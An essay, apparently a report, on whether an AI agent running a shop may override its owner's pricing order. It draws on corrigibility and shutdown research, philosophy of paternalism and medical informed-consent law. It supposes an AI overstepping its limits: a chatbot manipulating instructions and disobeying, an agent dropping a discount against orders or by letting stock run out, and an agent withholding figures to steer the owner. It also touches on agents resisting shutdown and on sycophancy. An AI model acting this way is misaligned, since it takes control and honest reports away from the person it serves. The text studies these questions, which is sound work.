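In an example from Carey and Everitt, a chatbot manipulates a user's instructions, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what it was told. It still shuts down exactly when it should, so it is shutdown aligned. If the user then comes to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot scores −1, while shutting it down would score 0. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent passes this kind of test for every change of values that doesn't make the person less vigilant if and only if the agent is obedient and ensures vigilance.

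Suppose that in May the shop owner really does care only about profit, and the agent learns this correctly. In June, one of the regulars becomes a close friend. An agent that still relies on what it learned in May will end the discount, even though doing so is no longer good for her. If it obeys when she tells it to stop, she doesn't have to wait for it to notice that she has changed.

The definitions of vigilance and caution are hard to apply because both refer to what is truly good for the principal. A designer who could check them exactly would already know most of what the agent is supposed to find out. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as favouring small or reversible actions and having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan.

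### How much of the shop to hand over

The owner sees only the agent's message that it is 99% sure she cares about nothing but profit, and she can't tell whether that confidence is justified. If the 99% is accurate, ending the discount against her order gains her an average of 0.99 × $500 − 0.01 × $1,500 = $480 a week. The override breaks even if agents this confident are right 75% of the time, and if they are right only 70% of the time, she loses an average of $100 a week.

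The owner could look at the agent's record in other shops, but that record is in dollars, so ending a discount that another owner kept for her regulars would count as a success. Asking the agent to consult her only when it is unsure wouldn't help much, because, as *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns, confidently wrong answers may escape human review that is triggered by low confidence. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people should keep control partly because they can spot evidence that an AI is mistaken or working outside its domain. This argument applies whether or not the owner has a right to decide. She hears her regulars talking, which gives her the evidence that the agent lacks.

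*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when a rational person should hand decisions to an agent. When the two share values, she should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if she "totally trusts" the agent. Total trust means that whenever she learns the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she comes to expect that too.

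If the agent's values may differ from the principal's, the condition is stricter. The agent must prefer one action to another whenever the principal would if she knew exactly what the agent believes and wants. In the case of the owner with the regulars, the condition fails as soon as she learns that the agent doesn't value their company.

Handing over some decisions is much easier to justify, but better information isn't always reason enough. Suppose a box contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal probability. On her own, Alice does best to open it, which gives her 2 on average. Bob knows one of the two values that aren't in the box, but he overestimates what each payoff is worth to her by 4 half the time and underestimates it by 3 the other half. If he decides, she gets about 1.92 on average, so she should decide herself.

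An agent may also have options that its principal lacks. In another example, Alice can reach three boxes and earns an average of 0.67 a box by choosing sensibly. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can reach two more boxes, so he averages 1.9. Alice could pay him a fee of 1.2 a box and still come out ahead. The shop owner might reasonably let her agent compare hundreds of suppliers and reorder stock, even if it gives price slightly too much weight, while keeping control of the discount herself.

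Herrmann and colleagues note that a principal can learn from experience which decisions to delegate, but that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. She can let the agent order umbrellas to find out whether it orders too many, but letting it sign a ten-year lease would be too risky a way to find out whether it should have that authority.

### What correction costs

If the agent is right and the owner never changes her mind, a veto that the agent obeys costs her $500 a week, or $26,000 a year. The agent can reduce this cost by arguing well or proposing a trial, but it can't always eliminate it.

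Training an agent to accept correction may also teach it to abandon correct views. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that if a model has learned that people mostly challenge wrong answers, it may give way even when the person is mistaken. The agent would then let the owner keep her discount but stop warning her about it. It should leave the price alone but keep telling her, when it matters, that the discount loses $500 a week.

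Some designs that aim to remove an agent's reason to resist shutdown also make it less capable in general. Thorstad calls this a "safety tax" and illustrates it with agents trained to have no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time. In a simple game where an agent collects coins, pressing a button extends play from two steps to five. An ordinary agent learns to press it and collects both coins. An agent with the special training picks a short or long game at random, and would do so however many extra coins the long game offered. Thorstad argues that running for longer is often useful to people as well. Whether the loss of capability is justified depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without the training, which he thinks nobody has yet established.

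Keeping the off switch working takes time and work too. Soares and colleagues ask how much an agent should spend on this, and they reject "at all costs" because the agent might then waste valuable resources checking over and over that it could still shut down. The shop's agent needs a more modest standard. It could keep the supplier contacts, passwords and price list where the owner can find them, so that she can switch it off on a Friday and still open on Saturday.

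## When is overriding someone for their own good justified?

Most of the reasons given so far for leaving the shop owner in charge assume that her agent might be wrong about her. Philosophers have also long argued about whether one person may overrule another who really is making a mistake. They often start with a case from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), in which a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and ask whether someone may grab him if nobody can warn him in time.

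Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the bridge example to distinguish two views. A soft paternalist would stop the man only to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist must let him go. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even then.

Joel Feinberg is the best-known defender of the soft view. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes his conclusion that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only if their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or if it has to step in briefly to find out whether it is. Dworkin went further in an early essay, which Arneson reads as allowing restrictions that make people better able to lead a rationally ordered life.

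Until the shop owner has seen the sales figures, her order to keep the discount is uninformed, so a soft paternalist could let the agent override it. But the discount loses only about $71 a day, so the agent can leave it running while it messages her. There was no time to warn the man on the bridge. If she understands the figures and repeats her order, an agent that drops the discount for her sake is practising hard paternalism. An owner who types 90% instead of 9% and then boards a long flight is much more like the man on the bridge, because the agent may be unable to warn her before she loses a lot of money.

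How much soft paternalism permits depends on what counts as understanding. Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, points out that people often only "sort of know" the relevant facts. A motorcyclist may be able to quote the accident statistics without ever having pictured life with a brain injury. He is informed if that means knowing the facts, but if it means appreciating them vividly, hardly anyone is informed about anything, and soft paternalism permits almost as much as hard paternalism does. An agent could exploit the stricter standard by treating the owner's continued disagreement as evidence that she hasn't really taken in a loss of $26,000 a year. The agent needs a test that she can pass while still disagreeing, such as whether she can say what the discount costs her.

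### Mistakes about means and mistakes about ends

Dworkin also distinguishes interfering with the means people choose from interfering with their ends. If a man is about to jump out of a window because he believes he will float gently to the ground, he is wrong about a fact, so someone who would interfere only with people's means may restrain him. If he is jumping because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous, restraining him would override his values.

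If the owner wants profit and thinks the discount raises it, she is mistaken about means. If she values her regulars more than the $500, dropping the discount overrules her ends. The agent may be unable to tell which is true, so even an agent designed to correct only people's means will sometimes overrule their ends.

A fully informed choice can also defeat a person's own ends. Suppose the owner believes the figures and wants profit above all, but keeps the discount because she can't face an empty shop. Stopping her would be hard paternalism, but it would override only her choice of means. People who defend intervention usually have cases like this in mind.

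### The case for intervening

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that people are often bad at reaching their own goals, and that others may "nudge" them, or steer them while keeping every option open and easy to choose. A cafeteria can put healthy food at eye level, and an employer can enrol staff in a pension plan and let them leave whenever they like. They add that some influence is unavoidable, since the cafeteria has to put the food somewhere. The agent likewise has to put something at the top of its weekly report to the owner. If it puts profit above takings, the owner will probably think harder about the discount.

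Dworkin doubts that the mildest nudges, such as warning labels, are paternalism, because they don't interfere with anybody's liberty. Critics worry more about nudges that work because people don't notice them or because people reason badly. Patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. The agent could exploit the same weakness in the way it words its reports.

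Openness removes part of this worry and may barely weaken the influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an experiment on end-of-life care in which a default had just as much effect when people knew why someone had chosen it. It also suggests that a nudge limits a person's autonomy if she would reject its influence once she learned of it, and the nudge would then stop working. By that test, if an agent's report would lose its effect once the owner knew why profit came first, the agent should write a different one.

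Conly objects to nudging because it manipulates people and still lets them ruin themselves. When she wrote, about 20% of American adults smoked despite education and financial pressure, and she thought most of them probably wished they didn't. She would ban cigarettes. She compares smokers to a man who is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. If he didn't believe her warning, she would pull his arm away from his mouth. She argues that many ordinary choices are similar, because flaws in reasoning keep people from reaching their own goals and more information doesn't fix those flaws.

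She does not want to give people better goals, however, and she sets four conditions for coercion:

- The activity really conflicts with the person's own long-term ends.
- The coercion works.
- Its benefits exceed its costs, including the psychological costs.
- It is the most efficient way to prevent the activity.

New York's ban on trans fats in restaurants meets all four conditions. The share of restaurants using them fell from 50% to under 2%, hardly anyone has a taste for them, and a year-long voluntary campaign had achieved nothing.

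Overriding the owner's discount is much harder to justify. It fails the first condition if she values her regulars. If she cares only about profit, it may still fail the second, because she can restore the discount as soon as she notices. It also fails the fourth until the agent has sent her the figures, which takes almost no effort. So even a philosopher who defends coercion gives the agent good reason to talk to her first.

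Joseph Raz's account of authority offers a different argument for letting the agent decide. Raz held that a person is normally subject to another's authority if she would act better on her own reasons by following the other's directives than by working things out alone. The owner has reasons to make a profit, and she might act on them better by following the directives of an agent that knows retail better than she does. Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well.

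According to *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll, 2012), the philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that this account seems to create authority where there is none. In an example from *Identity Threat*, Ursula may admit that Tina is better than she is at choosing what Ursula should study, but she is unlikely to admit that Tina is therefore entitled to choose for her. Similarly, the agent's knowledge of retail gives the owner a reason to take its advice, but it isn't clear how that knowledge could give the agent a right to set her prices.

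### The case against

One objection to overriding people for their own good is that they usually know best what is good for them. This objection doesn't require them to be right every time. If nobody can tell in advance which interventions will help, a rule that permits intervention may do more harm than a rule that forbids it, and judging each case separately will do no better.

Another objection is that choosing is part of a good life. Mill wrote that a man's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if it isn't best in itself. On this view, a shop run entirely on the agent's decisions could earn more and still be worth less to its owner. Conly replies that many choices are not worth making. She would like someone else to assess food additives so that she can think about things that interest her. Her reply gives the owner a good reason to let the agent order umbrellas,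 but it doesn't justify taking away the one decision the owner keeps insisting on.

A third objection is that paternalism is insulting. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, discusses Seana Shiffrin's influential version. In Shiffrin's account, a paternalist substitutes his own judgement or agency for another person's, in a matter that is legitimately theirs to control, because he regards his own as better. He thereby fails to respect their capacity to judge, their capacity to act, or their control over that matter.

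In an example from Fox, Angus is trying to give up smoking. Every morning his brother Malcolm, without talking to him, buys up all the cartons of Angus's favourite brand from the local shops. Malcolm violates none of Angus's rights and may well help him quit, but he is treating Angus like a child. An agent that ended the owner's discount by quietly letting the discounted stock run out would treat her in much the same way.

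Fox thinks the insult is an ordinary lack of respect, and that it is milder when the paternalist acts out of care. A caring paternalist who turns out to be wrong has a partial excuse. An AI agent probably couldn't use this excuse. Fox contrasts someone who cares about a person with an impartial utilitarian who interferes in people's lives to increase total happiness. An agent trained to raise a score for its users' results may be closer to the utilitarian.

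Conly denies that it is insulting to estimate someone's abilities accurately and act on that estimate. She adds that everyone shares the same flaws in reasoning, so these flaws give no group a claim to rule the others, and she leaves coercion to an elected government. This part of her argument doesn't transfer well to an agent. The agent would be judging one owner, nobody elected it, and it might not share the owner's flaws. If it reasoned better than everyone else, her reason for denying any group the right to rule would not apply to it.

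### If the agent really does predict better

Suppose the agent and the owner both forecast how satisfied she will be with her pricing decisions a year later. The agent is right 90% of the time and the owner 60%, and she knows both rates.

The objection that the principal knows her own good best is now much weaker. Conly doesn't want the state to arrange marriages or careers, partly because nobody can predict which will succeed. She mentions a film studio that decided Fred Astaire couldn't sing or act. An agent that could make such predictions would remove that reason, although Conly would still consider how much people lose when they can't pursue the partner or job they want. A harder objection to dismiss is that, under a rule allowing agents to override people whenever they know better, agents that only think they know better will do it too.

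The value a person places on making her own choices does not shrink when an agent forecasts better than she does, but a large enough loss can always outweigh it. Suppose the owner values making her own pricing decisions at $200 a week and otherwise cares only about profit. If ending the discount against her will raises her profit by $500 a week, she is $300 a week better off. If she valued deciding at $600 a week, she would be $100 a week worse off.

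If the agent is right that she judges prices badly, it has not underestimated her judgement, but it may still have insulted her, since insults can be true. Cornell argues in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* that paternalism is wrong in the way an insult is, because it implies that someone can't make good judgements for herself. Shiffrin also objects to taking over what is legitimately someone else's to control. That objection applies even if the agent's forecast is accurate, because the shop is still hers.

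### A will that settles the matter

Groll explains why people can have a complaint even when they get what they want. Bob has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. He understands the operation and refuses it because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. His doctor considers everything that bears on his good, including how much he dislikes the idea, and tells him she has decided he should not have the operation because he does not want it. Bob gets the outcome he wanted, but he can still object that the decision was never hers to make.

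The doctor treated Bob's will as one consideration about his good, and it happened to outweigh all the others. Groll calls a will that does this "substantially decisive". He thinks Bob's will should have been "structurally decisive", meaning that it settles what the doctor does regardless of what she thinks is good for him. She may still try to change his mind. Weighing the patient's will against other considerations is right for another patient, Carl, who is confused and lacks the capacity to make this decision.

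Groll's idea draws on Raz's notion of an exclusionary reason, which shuts other reasons out instead of outweighing them, so Raz's work is useful to both sides. Groll also compares orders with claims. Evidence that a claim is false gives people less reason to believe whoever makes it, but someone who knows an order will do no good can still have a reason to follow it if the matter is up to the person who gave it.

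In an assistance game, the agent treats the owner's will as one consideration about her good, so her will can be at most substantially decisive. A designer could add her enjoyment of making decisions as another feature, worth $200 a week, but the agent would still do the adding up. Like Bob's doctor, the agent lets her decide only when it judges that doing so is best, as in the off-switch game. To make her will structurally decisive, a designer would have to let the agent use its totals to advise her but never to justify overruling her.

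This kind of authority lets Bob refuse an operation but not necessarily demand one, because a surgeon may have reasons against it that are unrelated to Bob's good. Likewise, the owner can forbid a price change but isn't entitled to make the agent print a misleading label. But if the agent declines to run the discount purely for her own good, it is acting paternalistically by Groll's definition, even though she could set the discount herself.

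Groll also tries to explain why some paternalism is acceptable. Two employers, Eleanor and Zella, each ban trans fats from the company cafeteria for the good of their staff. Zella's staff had petitioned for the ban, while Eleanor's had unanimously opposed it. Groll thinks only Eleanor does wrong, because she acts on the belief that her staff are failing to use the good judgement they are capable of.

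But Eleanor might be right about her staff, just as the agent might be right about the owner. Groll calls it a hard question why she should not intervene in that case, and leaves it open because answering it would take an account of what makes autonomy valuable. This leaves a gap in the case against intervention by a superior agent. Hard paternalists have a gap too, because they must explain how being right about someone's good gives anyone the right to impose it. Mill put the burden of proof on the person who wants to interfere with an adult who has understood what she is choosing. That seems right for the discount, where the owner could recover from a mistake, but it is harder to accept for Bob, who may die.

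### Assistants designed for wellbeing

In 2026, *Position* proposed an optional wellbeing mode for chatbots that would let users choose their assistant's role. A concierge would carry out requests, a collaborator would think them through with the user, and a coach would challenge the user when it matters. The coach would briefly explain each challenge in terms of the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could always overrule it.

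*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that developers have concentrated on preventing harm and should also build systems that support human flourishing. It compares this focus on harm to that of psychology, which spent most of the twentieth century on illness before it began to study what makes a life go well.

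*Position* also sets out opposing views. Some critics say that any measure of wellbeing contains contested values, and that coaching can turn into coercion. Others expect intrusive, moralising assistants that people will stop using. Another objection concerns privacy, since a developer can't measure long-term wellbeing without tracking people after the conversation ends.

Supporters reply that today's assistants aren't neutral either, because training on approval and engagement also shapes people's lives, usually without anyone checking the results. Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to decide for themselves what wellbeing is. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a person authorises a system to help her act on her own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. Anyone who wants an assistant that simply follows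 instructions should be able to have one.

Neither proposal would let an assistant override anyone, so the dispute is really about steering. Consent answers much of the objection. If the shop owner picks the coach, she can hardly complain when it brings up the $500. (If she asks it to hold her to a plan later, when she no longer wants to follow it, she is trying to bind her later self, which is harder to justify.)

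But the owner's choice of a coach doesn't determine how the developer measures wellbeing. *Position* suggests reduced regret as one measure, but the result depends on when regret is measured. *Anti-Anti-Anti-Paternalism* (2007) describes research in which people who had put the present ahead of the future regretted it at first, but after enough time had passed, the people with regrets were those who had put the future first. A coach trained on regret after a month might tell the owner to work through the summer, while one trained on regret after ten years might tell her to close the shop and take a holiday. She probably wouldn't know which one she had. *Position* accepts that defaults, labels and interface design can steer people even when they have opted in, and recommends auditing these features.

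Such choices matter more when an AI system has many users. Laukkonen and colleagues cite an estimate that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. If one system served them all and misdirected one in a thousand, it would steer a million people into something that didn't suit them. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake everywhere, whereas human advisers make different mistakes and their clients can compare the advice they get.

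Mill also feared that a conservative society would use paternalistic laws to impose its customs on everyone, until people no longer differed much in character or values. Conly replies that people conform without being forced to, and may need help to resist conforming. A good coach could give that help by questioning what a user has picked up from the people around her. But if it led all its users towards the same answers, it would produce the uniformity Mill feared.

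Laukkonen and colleagues therefore want many legitimate centres of oversight, with communities able to adapt systems to their own values. This would make it harder for one company to spread its idea of a good life. It would do less to limit the influence of defaults, because most people keep them, which is why automatic pension enrolment works. If the agents of a million shop owners all put profit at the top of the weekly report by default, those owners will probably offer fewer discounts to their regular customers, even though no agent has overruled an owner.

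## What do doctors owe a patient who chooses against medical advice?

Doctors have long treated patients whose choices seem likely to harm them. For much of medicine's history, doctors decided for their patients and told them as little as they thought wise. Since the 1950s, judges in the United States and Britain have replaced that practice with informed consent, mostly through lawsuits over treatment that had gone badly. Informed consent is a patient's voluntary permission for treatment, given with an understanding of the options and risks.

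### What a doctor has to disclose

Surgeons have long needed a patient's permission to operate, but at first they only had to say what the operation was. According to LSU Law Center's *Informed Consent*, lawsuits over whether doctors must disclose more than that began in 1957 with the California Court of Appeal's *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees*. Martin Salgo's legs became paralysed after doctors injected dye into his aorta for an X-ray. The doctors admitted they hadn't explained the dangers. The judges held that a doctor is liable for withholding facts that a patient needs for "intelligent consent", and may not play down known dangers to get consent. But they left doctors some discretion over which risks to mention, because a complete list might frighten a nervous patient into refusing a fairly safe operation.

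The surgeon William Spence gave much the same reason for not telling a patient about a risk. In 1959 he operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old clerk with back pain. About 1% of such operations lead to paralysis, but Spence didn't mention this. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, he told her it was no more serious than any other. Canterbury fell out of his hospital bed the next day and within hours couldn't move his legs. He still needed crutches nine years later. Spence testified that telling patients about the risk was bad practice, partly because it might put them off surgery they needed.

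When the D.C. Circuit decided *Canterbury v. Spence* in 1972, most American courts required doctors to disclose only the risks that doctors customarily mentioned. The court rejected that test, reasoning that if the decision belongs to the patient, doctors' habits shouldn't determine how much the patient gets to know. It held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant. A doctor may stay silent in an emergency where the patient can't consent, or if hearing about the risk would do serious harm, but not just because the patient might refuse treatment.

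The same judges trusted patients less when it came to damages. A patient also had to show that a prudent person in the same position would have refused after hearing the risk, because anyone who has been injured is likely to say in hindsight that they would have refused. A patient who would have refused for unusual reasons might therefore win nothing.

British judges let medical opinion set the standard for much longer, until the UK Supreme Court decided *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* in 2015. Nadine Montgomery, who was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, was expecting a large baby in 1999. There was a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't mention this because she thought that serious injury was very unlikely and that women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she considered against their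 interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and 12 minutes passed between the appearance of his head and his delivery. He has severe disabilities that a planned caesarean would have prevented.

The UK Supreme Court adopted a test like the American one and added that a doctor must disclose a risk if she knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. Montgomery had said more than once that she feared the baby was too big. The lower courts held that this wasn't enough because she hadn't asked about specific risks, but a patient can hardly ask about a risk she has never heard of. Doctors had treated the size of a risk and whether to tell the patient about it as one question, but the Supreme Court said that only the first depends on medical expertise. The patient must also be able to understand the explanation, so a doctor can't meet the duty by giving her a lot of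 technical detail and a form to sign.

The shop agent could repeat McLellan's mistake. It might send the owner the $500 figure but leave out its forecast that most of her regulars would stop coming at full price, because it expects her to keep the discount if she knows. The agent could argue under the American test that the forecast wouldn't matter much to a typical shopkeeper, but it would have no excuse under the British test if the owner had ever told it how much she enjoys her regulars' company.

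### Who is able to decide

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes a checklist that many health professionals use for consent: the patient has the capacity to decide, the doctor discloses the relevant information, the patient understands it, and the patient chooses voluntarily. Capacity matters most in a dispute, because if a patient lacks it, someone else makes the decision.

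Capacity concerns one decision at one time, so a person may be able to choose her meals but not her chemotherapy. Zürcher, Elger and Trachsel (2019), in *The notion of free will and its ethical relevance for decision-making capacity*, list the four abilities that most accounts include:

- **Understanding.** The patient can grasp the information about the illness, the treatments and their risks.
- **Appreciating.** She can apply that information to her own situation.
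- **Reasoning.** Her beliefs are reasonably consistent, and she can draw conclusions from them.
- **Expressing a choice.** She can communicate her decision, if only by blinking.

Appreciation is easy to confuse with agreement. The encyclopedia describes an elderly woman with gangrene who could repeat her surgeons' warning that she might die unless they amputated her feet, but who then talked about what she would do once her feet had healed. She understood the warning but probably didn't appreciate that it was true of her. A Christian Scientist who expects prayer to cure him also rejects what his doctor says, but he does so because of a religious doctrine, and doctors are supposed to treat his case differently. Some theorists would also require patients to imagine what each outcome would feel like, but most people are bad at predicting their own feelings, so this standard would disqualify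 much of the population.

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* contains a similar test. *Undisclosed probing into decision-making capacity* (Talukdar, 2021) explains that a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. Someone who can't do this lacks capacity only if an impairment of the mind or brain is the cause. Assessors must presume capacity at the start and take all practicable steps to help the person decide. They may not treat someone as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". The judge in the Court of Protection's *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015) said that a capable adult doesn't have to justify a refusal to anyone, and that treating him anyway is a criminal assault, however kind the motive.

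The word "merely" means that an unwise decision can still prompt doctors to test a patient's capacity. Talukdar notes that doctors may scrutinize a patient's capacity when the patient's choice conflicts with what they think ideal. A patient who agrees to everything because of a complete misunderstanding may never be tested. Similarly, if an agent checked whether the owner had understood her sales figures only when she disagreed with it, it would miss any misunderstanding that led her to agree.

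Most theorists therefore want assessors to judge only how a patient reaches her decision. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert disagree. In their example, a severely depressed patient refuses electroconvulsive therapy because it terrifies her, although it has helped her before and nothing else has worked this time. Her reasoning is consistent, since she would rather die than have it. Culver and Gert would still declare her unable to refuse, because most reasonable people would judge her choice irrational. Their critics question applying the same standard to a dialysis patient who prefers death to many more years of treatment. Reasonable people disagree about how much suffering is too much, so a majority's opinion could take away that patient's right to decide.

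### Asking for more as the stakes rise

Many doctors and judges require a patient to have more decision-making capacity when a mistaken choice would do more harm, an approach known as the sliding scale. In Re T, a 1992 English case about a woman who had refused a blood transfusion, Lord Donaldson said doctors must consider whether her capacity had fallen below the level needed for a refusal of that importance.

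Assessments of a patient's decision-making capacity can take risk into account in two ways. When the stakes are higher, the assessor can require a higher level of ability, or can keep the level the same but require stronger evidence that the patient meets it. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications and found that 22 supported raising the level, 12 supported only requiring stronger evidence, and 7 supported neither.

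The version about evidence is easy to write down. Let p be the probability that a person is able to make the decision. Let H be the harm if she isn't able to and nobody stops her, and let A be the wrong of overruling her if she is. Leaving the decision to her is better when pA is greater than (1 − p)H, which means

p > H / (A + H)

Suppose the shop's agent counts overruling a capable owner as equal to a $500 loss. If the discount would cost her $500, the agent should leave the decision to her as long as it is more than 50% sure that she is capable. If the discount would cost her $4,500, it has to be more than 90% sure.

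Critics object that doctors estimate the harm themselves. A doctor who dislikes a patient's choice will tend to think it more harmful, demand more capacity, and then find that the patient doesn't have enough. The promise to respect every capable patient would then protect only those who agree with their doctors. The shop agent could make the same mistake without disliking the owner's choice. If its model leaves out the regulars, it will overestimate what the discount costs her and demand more proof of her competence than it should.

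The scale also implies that a patient may be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, which some critics find incoherent. Defenders reply that wrongly refusing a safe, life-saving treatment is far worse than wrongly accepting it. They add that requiring the same level of competence for every decision could restrict patients' freedom more, because a level high enough for life-and-death decisions would disqualify many people from making ordinary ones.

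*Difficult Capacity Cases*, a set of interviews with psychiatrists who work in general hospitals, includes the case of a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing. An assessor judged that she lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then found that certain foods were less likely to choke her than staff had thought, and a psychiatrist judged that she did have capacity. Supporters of a stricter standard for riskier choices would say that the lower risk made a lower standard appropriate, while critics would say that new facts about food can't have changed the woman's ability to decide.

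### Two patients who lived

C, whose full name the court kept private, was a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia who had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. In September 1993 he developed gangrene. *The Right to Choose* (1994) reports that a surgeon expected him to die very soon unless he had his leg amputated below the knee, and gave him at best a 15% chance of survival with milder treatment. C replied that he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". The surgeon would not amputate without his consent. C agreed to a smaller operation to remove the dead tissue, and the immediate danger passed.

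The hospital refused to promise that it would never amputate, so C went to court. His own psychiatrist testified that he was unable to decide, but nobody had told her that the danger had receded. The judge, Mr Justice Thorpe, thought her belief that C was about to die had influenced her assessment. An outside psychiatrist concluded that the illness had reduced C's capacity, but not enough to take the decision away from him. Thorpe agreed, finding that C had understood and remembered the information, believed it in his own way, and made a clear choice. The Independent's *Patient can refuse treatment* (1993) reported that Thorpe barred the hospital from amputating, then or in the future, without C's written consent. Later judges refined his criteria, and Parliament eventually put them into the 2005 Act. According to The Conversation's *Meet the man who gave you the right to say no*, C kept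 both legs until he died, and he did not die of gangrene.

C's survival doesn't prove that the surgeon was wrong, since people with a 15% chance of survival sometimes live. (The amputation itself carried a 15% risk of death.) It doesn't prove that Thorpe was right either, because he relied on how C had reached his decision, which he could examine without knowing how it would turn out. C was also no longer in immediate danger by the time of the hearing, so the case is less extreme than it first appears. A judge might have ruled differently a few weeks earlier.

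Dax Cowart's doctors overruled his refusal of treatment. In 1973, when he was 25, a gas explosion in Texas killed his father and burned about two-thirds of Cowart's body. He lost his sight and most of the use of his hands. For months he asked his doctors to stop treating him and let him die, and a psychiatrist who examined him found him competent. The doctors carried on with his mother's consent, and the treatment included regular baths in disinfectant that he found excruciating. Cowart later became a lawyer, married, and said he was happy, but he continued to say that the doctors had been wrong to treat him against his will.

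An agent that judged the doctors by outcomes alone would count his treatment as a success. Cowart valued the life they had saved but still denied that they had any right to force treatment on him. Someone who sides with the doctors can answer that several decades of good life outweigh the wrong. Cowart's complaint, like Bob's in Groll's example, was that the doctors had no right to do that weighing. His story is also only half of the evidence we would want, because if the doctors had stopped and he had died, he couldn't have told anyone whether he regretted his choice.

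In a published 1998 exchange with the legal scholar Robert Burt, Cowart said he had wanted to die mainly because nobody was controlling his pain. So the doctors may have had an option besides forcing treatment on him and letting him die. With better pain relief, he might have agreed to treatment.

### Four ways to be someone's doctor

Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel's *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992) sorts doctors into four models by what they assume about a patient's values. The table's last column applies each model to the shop.

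| Model | What the doctor assumes about the patient's values | What the doctor does | What the shop's agent would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | The doctor can tell what is best for the patient | Picks a treatment and presents selected facts to encourage consent | Send only the figures that favour ending the discount |
| Informative | The patient has settled values and knows them | Supplies the facts and carries out the patient's choice | Send all the figures and follow her order |
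| Interpretive | The patient's values are unclear or conflict | Helps the patient work them out, then suggests treatments that fit | Ask what she likes about a full shop, then suggest prices to match |
| Deliberative | The patient's values can develop through discussion | Argues for the health-related values that seem most worthwhile, without coercion | Argue that her income should matter more to her than a full shop |

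The informative model is enough for an owner who is only mistaken about profit. An owner torn between her income and her regulars needs the interpretive model, because more figures won't help her work out which she cares about more. However, an agent that interprets her values may introduce its own.

The Emanuels preferred the deliberative model for most purposes. It suits an AI agent less well, because patients may choose a doctor partly for the doctor's outlook, whereas one company's agent could press the same values on all its users.

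Patients differ over what they want from informed consent. *Patients' perceived purpose of clinical informed consent* (Hammami, Al-Gaai and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 488 people at a Saudi hospital who had recently had, or were about to have, a procedure that required written consent. Respondents ranked ten possible purposes of the consent process. About 65% ranked helping the patient decide among the top three purposes it should have, but only 46% ranked it among the top three it had in practice. Women were more likely than men to emphasise being informed, while men were more likely to emphasise making the decision.

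### Helping patients decide

A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that sets out a patient's options and their benefits and risks. In 2024 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled 209 randomised trials of decision aids with more than 107,000 participants. The reviewers found that decision aids raised people's knowledge by 12 points on a 100-point scale and made them 1.94 times as likely to judge the risks accurately. They found no evidence of harm, such as more anxiety or regret (results summarised in Riches, Johnson and colleagues, 2026, *The Meaning of Screening*).

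A patient can know the facts and still not know which of them should matter most to her. Some decision aids therefore include values clarification, meaning exercises that help people work out what they care about in a particular decision, such as listing pros and cons or dividing a budget of points among the features of each option. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) combined randomised trials of 43 such methods. The exercises reduced the share of people whose choices conflicted with their own values by 4 percentage points, and decisional conflict (roughly, how torn and unsure people feel about a choice) by 0.20 standard deviations.

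Those effects are small. For every 25 people who did an exercise, about one more made a choice that fitted their values. But the exercises are cheap, and patients keep the right to decide. A choice that fits someone's values may not serve their health, so the trials don't show whether people's lives went better afterwards.

The methods that best matched choices to values were forms of multicriteria decision analysis, in which the patient says how much each feature matters and a model calculates which option fits best. The shop's agent could do this with the owner. It should first tell her that the profit at stake is $500 a week, because people who rate "profit" in general may be thinking of their whole income. Suppose she then gives 40 points out of 100 to profit and 60 to her regulars' company. Full price is better for profit and the discount is better for company, so the discount scores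 60 and full price scores 40. An assistance game also turns values into a recommendation, but with this method the owner states the weights herself, sees the result, and can reject it.

A good decision aid will sometimes lead people away from what experts recommend. Riches and colleagues interviewed 17 pregnant women who had used an app about screening for genetic conditions such as Down syndrome. The American professional body for obstetricians recommends this screening for every pregnancy. One woman said the app's questions about her values had helped her decide against screening, because the result wouldn't change anything she did. A developer who measured the app by how many women agreed to screening would have counted her decision as a failure of the app.

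### How far an agent is like a doctor

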